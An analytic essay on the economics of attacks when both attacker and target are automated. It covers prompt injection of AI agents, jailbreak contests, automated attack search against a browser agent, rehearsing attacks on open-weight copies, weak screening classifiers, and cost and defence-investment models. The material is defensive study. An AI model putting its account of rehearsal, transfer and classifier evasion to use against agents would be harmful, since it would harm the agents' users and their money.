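# The Economics of Attacks When Attacker and Target Are Both Automated

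## When software attacks software instead of people

The economics of automated attacks is the study of how much it costs to trick a decision-maker, and how much it is worth paying to prevent this, when programs do work that people used to do. Fraud has traditionally needed a person at each end. Someone wrote the letter or made the phone call, and someone else believed it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the letter. Companies also sell products in which a model reads the letter and acts on it, including products that sort mail, edit code and buy things. Wang and Saxena (2026) note in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that the retail broker Robinhood lets customers connect such a product to their accounts and have it trade shares. With a program at both ends, fraud needs very little human labour, and the need for labour was a large part of what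 kept the number of attacks down.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is an AI system that reads outside material and takes actions on someone's behalf, such as a program that goes through a user's inbox and pays the invoices it finds. A chatbot that only answers questions isn't an agent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, describes the loop that a typical agent runs. The agent takes in standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It picks a tool, such as a web search or a payment form, runs it, and gets text back. That text goes into the same working memory as the instructions, and the loop starts over. Markers separate the pieces, but the model processes everything as one stretch of text, so it can mistake text from a fetched web page for an order from the user.

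A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model comply with a request it is meant to refuse, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to write a phishing email. A jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain is a *universal jailbreak*, and anyone who has it can reuse it.

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, to make it serve the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this as social engineering by a third party, neither the user nor the AI. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that the recruiter's screening model approves it. Under the broader definition in the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the CV would be an *indirect* prompt injection.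 The narrower sense applies throughout.

*Attack success rate* is the share of either attempts or targeted tasks on which an attack works, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But after seeing the models' responses, they sent only 67,634 attacks to the judges, and the same successes are 12.8% of that number. Per attempt, success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

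The *fixed cost* of an attack is what the attacker pays once, such as the computing bill for training a program that searches for prompt injections. The *marginal cost* is what each additional attempt or target adds, and it can be very small. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) calculated the cost of fake ratings in a public registry where AI agents carry reputation scores. The median cost of a fake rating was $0.0027 on the cheapest of three networks and $0.055 on the most expensive. A single top rating was enough to lift the median agent's score past the threshold for trust.

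In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft bases an account of online crime on the difference between scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many users they reach, and attacks that take effort for each user. Herley wrote it when about two billion people were online and nobody had a software agent to attack. Bulk phishing mail is scalable, but a con that depends on knowing the victim is not. Herley expected most people never to meet such a con, because the effort is worthwhile only against unusually valuable targets. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, also by Herley, classes any attack that cannot be completely automated as non-scalable, and judges that most types of attack are in that group. Programs that can do the work for each target could make some of those attacks scalable.

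### Four cases

When a person attacks a person, the attacker supplies the labour, and the attack can go only as fast as human persuasion. In Herley's example, the advance-fee scam, the first mailing is automatic, but every reply begins a long stretch of manual work. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* observes that successful scams are often slow because the scammer has to build trust over a long series of contacts. This work takes many people. UN News (2026), covering a report by the UN human rights office, gives an estimate of at least 300,000 people working in scam operations across South-East Asia. Traffickers have supplied the scam compounds with victims from 66 countries, which suggests that the business badly needs labour.

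When software attacks a person, a model can write a different message to lure each target. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that tailoring an attack to each victim used to be prohibitively expensive and that AI agents lower its marginal cost. The passage is about what intruders do once they are inside a computer, but the reasoning seems to apply to these messages too. The victim is now the bottleneck, because people sleep, ignore mail and may take a day to answer.

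In the contest, people attacked software. Each contestant made about 585 attempts on average over roughly three weeks, and all the labour was on the attacking side. The models answered whenever someone typed, so the pace was limited by how long a person needed to think of something new and write it down. Skill was also scarce, and Dziemian and colleagues think that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

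OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to attack the agent inside Atlas, OpenAI's browser. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator predicts how the agent would react, and the attacking model uses the result to revise its proposal. It repeats this several times before settling on a final version. People still build and pay for the system, but their labour becomes a fixed upfront cost. After that, the pace depends on the computing budget and on how many requests the target's owner allows. Published research had only partly moved in this direction by October 2025. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang, Li and colleagues had collected by then, 14 used automated search to find attacks, while 16 relied on handwritten templates.

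Real attacks can straddle these cases. One person can write one false post, and every agent that follows the feed will read it.

### What is different about a machine target

Someone who wants to fool an AI agent can often practise on a copy first, which a con artist cannot do with a human victim. This *rehearsal* can be done by opening an account with the same product or by downloading an open-weight model (one whose files anybody can run) as a stand-in. The stand-in is useful because of *transfer*, meaning that an attack found on one target sometimes works on another. For that reason, NIST names open-weight models as a feasible route to attacking closed systems. David C advises owners to watch for failed tool calls, since attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, but failures on a private copy don't appear in the victim's log. Owners can rehearse too, and with more information.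 OpenAI's attacking model has access to the target's reasoning, which the company does not show to outside users.

Many people run the same model, so an attack that works on one copy may work on others. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single adversarial prompt can make every agent built on one base model fail at the same time. Wang and Saxena put the cost of each additional victim at zero dollars, because one post reaches every trading agent on the feed. They inferred this from how feeds work and did not run many agents together or measure how many real ones share a feed. Their results also suggest that copies of a model may not be equally vulnerable. One type of false material changed the agent's decision 91% of the time when it was about to hold a share and 12% of the time when it was about to buy. Posts reused on a different stock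 without tailoring worked 7% of the time.

The contest also gives mixed evidence on whether attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models. They also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. Because contestants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model for use on the next, the contest may overstate how readily attacks transfer without such adaptation.

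A machine does not tire, but it may also keep no memory of past attempts. People remember who cheated them, and the essay on Schneier on Security adds that they have an interruption reflex, which makes them stop or ask the boss when something feels off. Language models do not learn defences from repeated encounters in this way, so an attacker whom a shopkeeper would throw out after the second try can come back a thousand times and get the same reception. The contest data fit this, since successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. The essay also calls current models far more gullible than people, but this is hard to assess. Attacks on the best model in the contest succeeded 0.5% of the time, and nobody ran the same contest on people.

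The owner of an automated target can repair every copy at once, whereas a firm whose staff fall for a trick has to retrain them one by one, and the training may not last. In December 2025 OpenAI sent a retrained model to all Atlas users after its own attacking model had found a new class of prompt injections. The time between an attack's first use and the repair that stops it is the *patch window*. An owner who finds the attack first, by *red-teaming* (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), may be able to stop it before anyone uses it, leaving no patch window. Such a repair covers the attacks the owner knows about and others like them. It doesn't remove the underlying weakness, and OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

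The owner can also use *screening*, in which a program checks every message before the agent acts on it. No firm could afford to have people check all its mail. A program can do it cheaply, but the cheap checks may do little against a good attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested classifiers on attacks that misrepresent the situation and avoid the usual vocabulary of injected commands. The classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where a coin toss gets 0.5. OpenAI concedes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because catching one is about as hard as catching a lie. The company instead proposes limiting what a fooled agent can do, much as a shop limits the refunds a customer-service worker may give. Wang, Li and colleagues found that firmer defences, which police the agent's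 actions, could cost up to three times as much to run as the undefended agent.

### Machine speed

Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts before a person looks at a log. The clearest figures come from break-ins through code. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) cites one in which investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions that AI agents took over four and a half days. That averages one every 22 seconds, so a person who checked the log each morning would find about 3,900 new entries.

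Software could attempt manipulation much faster than people do. A program that held 100 conversations at once, each lasting thirty seconds, would make 12,000 attempts an hour. In just under 23 hours, it would match the number of attempts that 464 contestants made in about three weeks. People may not learn much from the logs afterward, which Dziemian and colleagues consider too long and complex to inspect effectively. In most of their scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer gave no hint of it.

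An automated target is fast too. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and within three minutes the S&P 500 had lost an estimated $136 billion. Wang and Saxena point out that a supervised trading desk at least had those three minutes to doubt the report, although that evidently wasn't enough time for the market as a whole. An agent that trades on its own takes its position as soon as it has processed the news.

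### Manipulation and break-ins

This section covers manipulation, which means getting a decision-maker to choose wrongly, rather than breaking into software through a flaw in its code. For a defender's budget, the main difference between the two is whether a repair lasts. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a command into a website form and the database behind it runs the command. Programmers can prevent this with queries that never let the database treat a visitor's text as a command, and the attack is now rare. A language model receives instructions and data as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, so programmers can't separate the two in the same way. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly.

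Researchers at Google DeepMind compare such attacks to altering traffic signs to mislead self-driving cars, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. A car whose code has no bugs will still take the wrong turn if the sign has been altered.

Attackers can also manipulate an agent without prompt injection. Wang and Saxena gave a trading agent false news containing no instructions, which changed 62% of its decisions on average, compared with 14% for prompt injections. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so these percentages may not hold for current models. The gap still matters because a defender who pays only to keep out hidden instructions has no protection against false information.

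Automation could plausibly lower or raise the cost of a successful attack. It removes labour from each attempt, which should make success cheaper. But if the target's owner can rehearse attacks as well as the attacker can, and repair every copy overnight, working attacks may become harder to find and stop working sooner. Or the total cost may stay about the same while spending shifts from attacking each victim to the search that comes before the first one. How much a defender should spend depends on which of these happens.

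## Theory: what an attacker pays for each success

### The cost curve

An attacker who wants money has to take in more than the attack costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a toy model in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. They had break-ins through software flaws in mind, but the arithmetic also fits manipulation. With failed attempts and the cost of contacting each target added, the expected profit of a campaign is:

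N(pv − c) − F

N is the number of targets the attacker reaches before someone fixes the weakness, and p is the chance of success against each one. Each success is worth v, c is the marginal cost of a target, and F is the fixed cost. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* argues that the costs of finding victims and of turning access into money must be counted, so c includes the cost of finding the target, and v is what remains after cashing out.

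The attacker spends F + Nc in total and can expect Np successes. Dividing the spending by the successes gives the cost per success:

(F/N + c) / p

The cost of attacking one target is its share of the fixed cost plus its own marginal cost. Dividing this by p, the fraction of targets on which the attack works, gives the cost per success, including the money spent on failures. If each target costs 10 cents in total and the attack works on one in 50, a success costs $5.

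An attacker breaks even at N = F/(pv − c) targets. One who has spent $1,000 upfront and expects to net $2 per target needs 500. If c is larger than pv, every extra target adds to the loss, so the attack is worth scaling up only if p is above c/v. That threshold can be very low. If each target costs one cent and each success earns $100, one success in 10,000 covers the cost of the attempts. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* concludes from similar reasoning that AI agents can be effective attackers without being expert ones. Carlini and colleagues add that unreliability, which rules language models out of many legitimate jobs, matters little here. If 10% of attacks fail because the model reported a flaw that wasn't there, the attacker loses about 10% of the value.

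Because p is the denominator in the cost of each success, a defence that halves p doubles that cost. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small open-weight model to consider where a conversation is heading before each reply. The attack success rate on a set of harmful tasks, averaged over seven methods of jailbreaking through long conversations, fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. If a conversation costs the attacker the same as before, each success now costs about 5.2 times as much, though a success that used to cost a few cents would still be cheap.

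The fixed cost explains why attackers used to leave obscure targets alone. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack on a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. F/N is therefore much higher for the small program. They expect language models to lower F enough to make such programs worth attacking. An agent that only one small firm uses could become worth attacking for the same reason.

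### Trying the same target again

Suppose the attacker can try each target up to k times, and c is now the cost of one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and k at 100, this is 63%. It is below 100% because some targets would give way more than once in 100 attempts and others not at all.

Persistence lowers the fixed cost per success but not the marginal cost. An attacker who stops at the first success makes 1/p attempts per success on average, whatever the value of k, so the marginal cost stays at c/p. But the same list of targets now yields 63 times as many successes, and F is spread over all of them. Attackers who can't tell when they have succeeded send all 100 attempts to every target, which raises their marginal cost per success from 100c to about 158c.

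The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. A person who has refused once may be more wary the second time, which lowers p. A program set to give the same answer to the same input will refuse a repeated message every time, so the attacker has to change the message. Many deployed models vary their answers at random, and if they also keep no memory of earlier attempts, the formula may describe them better than it describes people.

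### Targets that are copies

Attack outcomes are also not independent when the targets are copies of one another. If an attack has a 5% chance of working on each of 50,000 independent agents, the attacker can expect 2,500 successes and will usually get within 100 of that number. If the agents are exact copies in the same situation, the average is still 2,500, but the attack has a 5% chance of working on all 50,000 and otherwise works on none.

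Real agents are somewhere in between, since they run on the same models but have different instructions, tools and users. Let ρ be the correlation between outcomes at any two targets, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The variance in the number of successes is then Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. When N is large, even a small ρ accounts for most of the variance. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 49 successes to about 3,400, which is more than the average number of successes.

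Wang and Saxena found that the success of false reports against their trading agent was close to all or nothing. Two of their 62 reports changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks every time. Changing how such a report looked, but not what it claimed, could cut its success rate from 100% to 0%. A successful attack led the agent to place about $16,000 of orders. If a thousand such agents read the same feed and reacted alike, they would trade $16 million on one false post.

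Different models can share weaknesses too. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) estimated how many different jailbreaks an attacker needs to break every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on the output of Claude Opus 4.6. For a less varied group of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 1.7 over the same two steps. If every jailbreak costs the same to find, the fixed cost of breaking the whole group fell by 29% for the eight models and by 47% for the six. These estimates assume the attacker has full access to the models' inner workings, which is realistic only for open-weight models.

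Buying models from different companies may not make their failures independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes. Both papers study errors in general, and models that share mistakes may not fall for the same attacks, but these results make it risky to assume that they won't.

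Correlation also weakens double-checking. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1%, whereas two copies of one checker may still miss close to 10%. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that such copies can look reliable because they agree.

The attacker's main uncertainty is now whether the attack works, rather than which targets will fall for it. If an attack fails, sending it to another thousand copies is pointless, but a different attack may succeed. If each new attack has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 14 works is slightly better than even. An attacker with a private copy of the target can test all 14 there and launch only one that works. This makes a campaign that would probably have earned nothing fairly safe.

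### The four cases in numbers

The table applies the formula to the four pairings of attacker and target. Every figure is illustrative, including the value of $2,000 per success used in all four cases. Measured prices come from experiments on automated jailbreak search.

| Attacker and target | F | c | p | N | Targets needed to break even | Cost per success | Cost per success if N is 100 times smaller |
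|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person attacks person | $500 | $20 | 2% | 1,000 | 25 | $1,025 | $3,500 |
| Software attacks person | $2,000 | $0.50 | 1% | 20,000 | 103 | $60 | $1,050 |
| Person attacks software | $4,000 | $0.01 | 5% | 5,000 | 41 | $16.20 | $1,600 |
| Software attacks software | $20,000 | $0.01 | 5% | 50,000 | 201 | $8.20 | $800 |

When a person attacks a person, each success costs $1,025. Labour accounts for $1,000 of that, because the con artist spends an hour on each of 50 people to find the one who pays. When software attacks people, each success costs $60, even with a success rate half as high. Marginal cost still makes up $50 of that, because the program has to hold a conversation with every sceptic.

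Almost all the cost of attacking software is fixed. A person who spends 200 hours at $20 an hour finding an attack, then uses a script to send it out, pays $16 per success for the search and 20 cents for the sending. In this example, an automated attacker costs five times as much to build but reaches ten times as many targets, which halves the cost per success. It also needs the most targets to break even. If a success were worth only $500, the con artist would lose money on every call, while the other three attacks would still be profitable.

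N is the attacker's speed multiplied by the time until the repair, so a shorter patch window lowers N. The last column shows the effect of a repair that comes 100 times sooner. The con artist's cost per success rises about 3.4 times, because most of it was labour that varies with the number of calls. For software attacking software, the cost rises 98 times, to $800. A quick repair therefore removes most of the advantage of automation. The attack still makes money if each success brings in $2,000, but not if it brings in $500.

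An attacker can run a large risk of losing money even when the average window is long enough to make a profit. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the times to discovery and repair as random, though its parameters are illustrative too. Suppose the repair comes after 500 targets on average and, until it comes, is equally likely to arrive at any moment. There is then a 33% chance that it arrives before the automated attacker has reached the 200 or so targets needed to break even.

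Rehearsal raises F, because testing on a copy costs money, but it also raises p. Suppose another $5,000 of testing raises p from 5% to 50% in the last row. The cost per success falls from $8.20 to $1.02, or from $800 to $100 with the short window. As long as c is negligible, rehearsal lowers the cost per success whenever it multiplies p by more than it multiplies F. It also takes no time from the patch window. Owners can rehearse too, though in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) more spending on defence also raises the attacker's return on AI, because there is more defence to erode.

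### Mass attackers and targeted attackers

Herley worked out much of this before language models. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* compares Carl, who runs scalable attacks, with Klara, who picks her targets one by one. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If Carl broke even on that campaign, each email cost him $0.000008. Klara could reach 386 people for the same $2,800 if she spent an hour on each at the minimum wage.

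Carl reaches about 900,000 times as many people as Klara, so to match him, her success rate multiplied by her value per victim must be about 900,000 times his. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for one tailored to them, an improvement of only 4.5 times. The rest has to come from value, so Klara must target people who have far more to steal than the average. This works only if wealth is concentrated and she can see who has it. Wealth is concentrated enough that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average, which makes everyone else a poor prospect for Klara.

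Carl's v falls as mass attacks spread, because when many people can steal the same thing automatically, its price drops. Herley cites an estimate that the owners of a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned only $2.7 million from it. The $2,000 per success in the table would probably fall once thousands of attackers had the same software.

### Why a scammer might want to sound implausible

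Klara has trouble knowing whom to pursue. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley treats this as a problem of false positives. A fraction d of the population is viable, meaning they would eventually pay. Pursuing a viable person brings a net gain G, and pursuing anyone else wastes C. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). This is the earlier condition that p must exceed c/v, since d is the chance of success and G + C is the gain before costs. If one person in a hundred is viable, the net gain from each victim must be more than 99 times the cost of a wasted attempt.

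When that condition fails, the scammer can still profit by pursuing only the most promising people. Herley works through an example in which each victim brings in nine times the cost of a wasted attempt, and the scammer can rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of the viable people. If one in a hundred is viable, that share drops to 34%, and the number of victims falls by a factor of 24. Pursuing the rest would take too much time on people who never pay.

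Herley uses this to explain why scam emails so often mention Nigeria or its neighbours, although many people associate such stories with fraud. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% some other West African country. The scammer's manual work starts with the replies, so an absurd story helps by putting off people who would see through the scam later. The few who still answer are the ones most worth the effort. A more believable email would bring in more replies and more victims, but less profit.

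### What automated follow-up changes

When a program handles the replies, an attacker has little reason to filter. In Herley's example, with one person in a hundred viable, if C falls a hundredfold, the attacker does best by pursuing about 98% of the viable people instead of 34%, and more than 60% of everyone else, up from 1.3%. The opening message no longer has to drive anyone away, so theory predicts more believable scams and many more people drawn into long conversations that earn the attacker nothing.

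Cheap follow-up also makes a run of bad luck easier to afford. Herley considers a scammer who spends $20 on each target and succeeds with one in a thousand. There is a 37% chance that the first thousand targets yield nothing, in which case the scammer has lost $20,000 and can't tell whether the plan is bad or just unlucky. At two cents per target, the same run of failures costs $20.

One defence Herley proposed, flooding scammers with decoys (people or accounts that look promising but never pay), becomes less effective for the same reason. An hour with a decoy is expensive for a human scammer but costs very little for an attacker using a program. Decoys may still help defenders find out early what attackers are doing.

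Klara benefits as well, but less than one might expect with the least valuable targets. On Herley's spam figures, a 4.5-fold increase in successes would be worth about $0.000028 per email, so personalising the message must cost less than that. When Carlini and colleagues had cheap language models search half a million emails for passwords and other secrets, it cost $60 to $100, or $0.00012 to $0.0002 per email. At those 2025 prices, reading just one message about each recipient would have cost four to seven times what personalisation was worth, but tens of thousands of times less than an hour of Klara's time. A whole conversation would cost more than reading one email, but it could still cost far less than that hour. Klara could then profit from people who were not valuable enough to justify her time and who took too much effort for Carl.

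Another obstacle in Herley's account is that a scammer needs victims in order to learn what victims look like, and when they are rare there is little to learn from. If the target is an agent, the attacker can test attacks on a copy of it and learn whether the product is vulnerable without a single real victim, though not which of the product's users have money in their accounts.

### Is persuasion the bottleneck?

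The main objection is that fooling the target may never have been the hard part. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, studied thefts from American consumers' bank accounts. Federal rules limit a consumer's loss to $50, and most banks refund everything. Banks can afford this only because they can reverse any transfer that needs just a password. Otherwise customers could send money to themselves, report a theft and collect a refund.

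So the thief needs a *money mule*, someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on by a method that can't be reversed. The mule usually believes the job is real. In their example, a thief moves $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 onward. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes back the $9,000, leaving the mule $8,100 in debt. Most mules handle only one transfer. Cisco estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule.

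The prices of stolen passwords fit this explanation. Sellers asked at most about 5% of an account's balance for its password, and one offered accounts with a face value of $10 million for $500. At those rates, the password to the $9,000 account would be priced between 45 cents and $450. If stealing passwords became free, the thief would save that much on a transfer that costs $900 in commission. However, these are asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published case of anyone observing a completed sale.

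In the formula, this caps the number of successes that earn money. If the attacker can cash only M of them, revenue is v times the smaller of Np and M. Suppose that M is 50 in the earlier table, and that each attacker stops after 50 successes. The con artist, who expected only 20, still makes $19,500. Software attacking software drops from nearly $5 million to about $80,000, which is less than the $96,000 that a person attacking software would make, because 50 successes are too few to justify the cost of the search system. Software attacking software still makes about four times as much as the con artist, down from 255 times without the cap.

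Under such a ceiling, cheaper persuasion gains the attacker little. For software attacking people, halving the marginal cost would gain the attacker $1,250 over the whole campaign, less than the $1,950 from cashing one more success. The objection is therefore correct wherever Np is well above M, and the best defence there may be to make cashing out harder.

*Gaming Consensus* (2026) models the cost of manipulating a system in which users vote on fact-checks. It estimates that maintaining the fake accounts costs orders of magnitude more than training the model or casting the votes, so a better or cheaper model would save the attacker almost nothing. The estimate covers attacks with 5 to 15 votes and a few dozen accounts, and much larger attacks might have different costs.

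But M depends partly on the cost of persuasion. Florêncio and Herley describe recruiting a mule as itself a con, and software that can talk people into things could presumably talk them into being mules, which would raise M. It wouldn't remove the ceiling, because the mule would still have to show identification and sign for the transfer, and the transfer would still have to get past banks' fraud detection.

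If a bank refunds payments made by a deceived agent, it will want to be able to reverse them, for the same reason as with stolen passwords, and the thief will still need a money mule. If the bank instead treats them as the customer's own payments and refuses refunds, the customer bears the loss and the thief may not need a mule.

Some attacks don't need a mule. A blackmail victim sends the money personally, and Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model could find blackmail material in a company's email without human help. Someone who fools trading agents could profit by betting on the price movement in advance. Wang and Saxena gave their attacker no capital or brokerage account, so they measured changes in the agents' decisions, not profits.

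An attacker who wants to cause damage has nothing to cash out, so no ceiling applies. Florêncio and Herley considered it good news that hackers had turned from sport to money, because getting away with money is much harder than "simply smashing things up".

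## Theory: attackers and defenders who both invest

The cost of a successful attack depends heavily on p, the chance that an attempt works, and both sides can spend money to change p. Attackers can rehearse more or rent a better model, while defenders can retrain the agent, screen its mail or take away some of its powers. How much a defender should spend therefore depends on how attackers will react, but the best-known model of security spending leaves out that reaction.

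### A threat that never reacts

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) considers a firm deciding how much to spend on protecting a set of data, such as a customer list. The firm's expected loss is the damage from a breach times the probability of one. Each dollar spent on security lowers this probability, but by less than the dollar before. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

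In one version of the model, spending z divides the probability of a breach by 1 + αz, where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose the expected loss is $400,000 and the first $100,000 of spending halves it, which saves $200,000. The next $100,000 would cut the risk from a half to a third of its original level and save only about $67,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, or 25% of the expected loss, and the best share is never higher than that in this version.

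Gordon and Loeb proved for two families of such formulas that the best spending is below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. Lelarge showed in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) that this cap holds whenever each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before. Under this condition, if the best spending leaves a fraction q of the original risk, it is at most −q ln q times the expected loss, and −q ln q never exceeds 1/e.

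In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed formulas that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but exceed the cap, under which the best level of spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. If one smoothness condition is relaxed, the share can approach 100%. In that extreme case, a fixed sum removes practically the whole threat, and each dollar up to that sum buys almost as much protection as the one before. Removing an agent's ability to pay strangers might be such a defence.

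The best amount to spend on security can also be zero. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, security is worth buying only if the initial probability of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range there is little risk to remove, and above it protection costs too much for the risk it removes.

All these results assume that the firm's spending does not affect how often attackers target it. Gordon and Loeb also leave out correlated risks, which matter a great deal when thousands of customers run copies of one agent. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the framework to attacks that come in bursts.

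### An attacker who reacts

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who sees the defences and then decides how many times to attack. The attempts are independent, and the attacker stops when another one would cost more than it is worth. The attacker doesn't attack at all if the chance of success per attempt is below roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a breach. Ebel and Mitra call the defensive spending needed to lower the chance to that level the *Price of Deterrence*.

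In one example from the model, scaled here to dollars, a breach costs the defender $10,000 and earns the attacker the same amount. Each attempt costs the attacker $1,000 and has a 75% chance of success against an undefended system. The attacker then makes about 1.9 attempts (the model allows fractions), and the probability of a breach is 93%.

Under Gordon and Loeb's formula, this defender spends $1,740. The chance of success per attempt falls to 27%, but the attacker responds by making 3.6 attempts, so the probability of a breach falls only to 69%. Spending $6,880 lowers the chance per attempt to 9.5%, and the attacker gives up. The defender's total cost, counting spending and expected loss, is $9,280 with no defence, $8,610 with Gordon and Loeb's amount and $6,880 with deterrence. The defender therefore does best by spending 74% of the undefended loss, twice the 37% cap.

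When a defender spends too little to deter attacks, much of the money only makes the attacker try harder. A small change in the system's initial vulnerability can therefore switch the defender's best choice from full deterrence to no defence. In another example, $100,000 is at stake and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. If each attempt has a 79% chance of success before any spending on defence, the defender should spend about $90,000. At 81%, deterrence costs more than the expected loss, so the defender should spend nothing.

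Automation makes attempts cheaper, and in this model that can make defense not worth the money. If an attempt in the $10,000 example cost $100 instead of $1,000, deterrence would cost about $74,000, more than seven times the amount at stake. Spending $1,740 would only lower the probability of a breach from 99% to 97%. The defender would do best to buy none of this protection and look for a way to make a breach less damaging.

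Ebel and Mitra assume that costs rise in proportion to effort, and they leave large fixed costs to future work. But nearly all the cost is fixed for an automated attacker who sends one attack to many copies of an agent, so defenders have to make the whole campaign unprofitable to deter it. In the earlier illustrative example of software attacking software, they would have to lower the success rate from 5% to about 0.02%. A firm with one of the 50,000 agents has almost no influence on whether the attacker goes ahead, but the company that supplies the model to all of them does.

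### When defence makes attack tools worth buying

James Bono, in *The Adversarial Discount*, lets both sides invest in AI. The probability of a breach is:

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

Here q₀ is the probability of a breach before either side invests, a is the attacker's investment and d is the defender's. The strength of the attack, h(a), starts at 1 and rises with a. The effectiveness of each unit of defence, δ(a), starts at δ₀ and falls as a rises. The defender's amount of useful information about attacks is s. In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the starting odds of a breach by h(a) and divides them by 1 + δ(a)ds.

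The attacker's spending makes attacks stronger whatever the defender does. It also erodes defences, for example by training attacks to get past a particular filter. Eroding defences gains the attacker nothing if the defender has bought none, so the defender's spending can raise the attacker's return.

For example, suppose the probability of a breach starts at 50%, and a package of AI tools makes attacks 20% stronger and defences half as effective.

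| Strength of defence (δ₀ds) | Breach probability without the tools | Breach probability with the tools | Attacker's gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 54.5% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1 |
| 3 | 20.0% | 32.4% | 12.4 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 8.3 |
| 30 | 3.1% | 7.0% | 3.9 |

If a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker and the tools cost $10,000, the tools are worth buying only against the two defenders with strengths of 1 and 3. The undefended target is easy enough to breach without them, and they help too little against the strongest defences. Moderate defence still helps, because even with the tools the attacker succeeds less often than against no defence. But it gives the defender less protection than the 33.3% or 20% from a test against today's attackers would suggest.

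Bono summarises the contest in an *arms race ratio*, the effect of one more unit of attacker investment on the probability of a breach, divided by the effect of one more unit of defence:

R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)ds) / [h(a)δ(a)s] + |δ′(a)|d / δ(a)

The primes mark rates of change. The first term comes from stronger attacks and the second from eroded defences. When R is below 1, an extra unit of defence has more effect than an extra unit of attack. Both terms grow with d, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by investing more. The units are levels of AI use, not dollars, so if a unit of defence costs ten times as much as a unit of attack, the defender may get less from each dollar than the attacker does, even when R is below 1.

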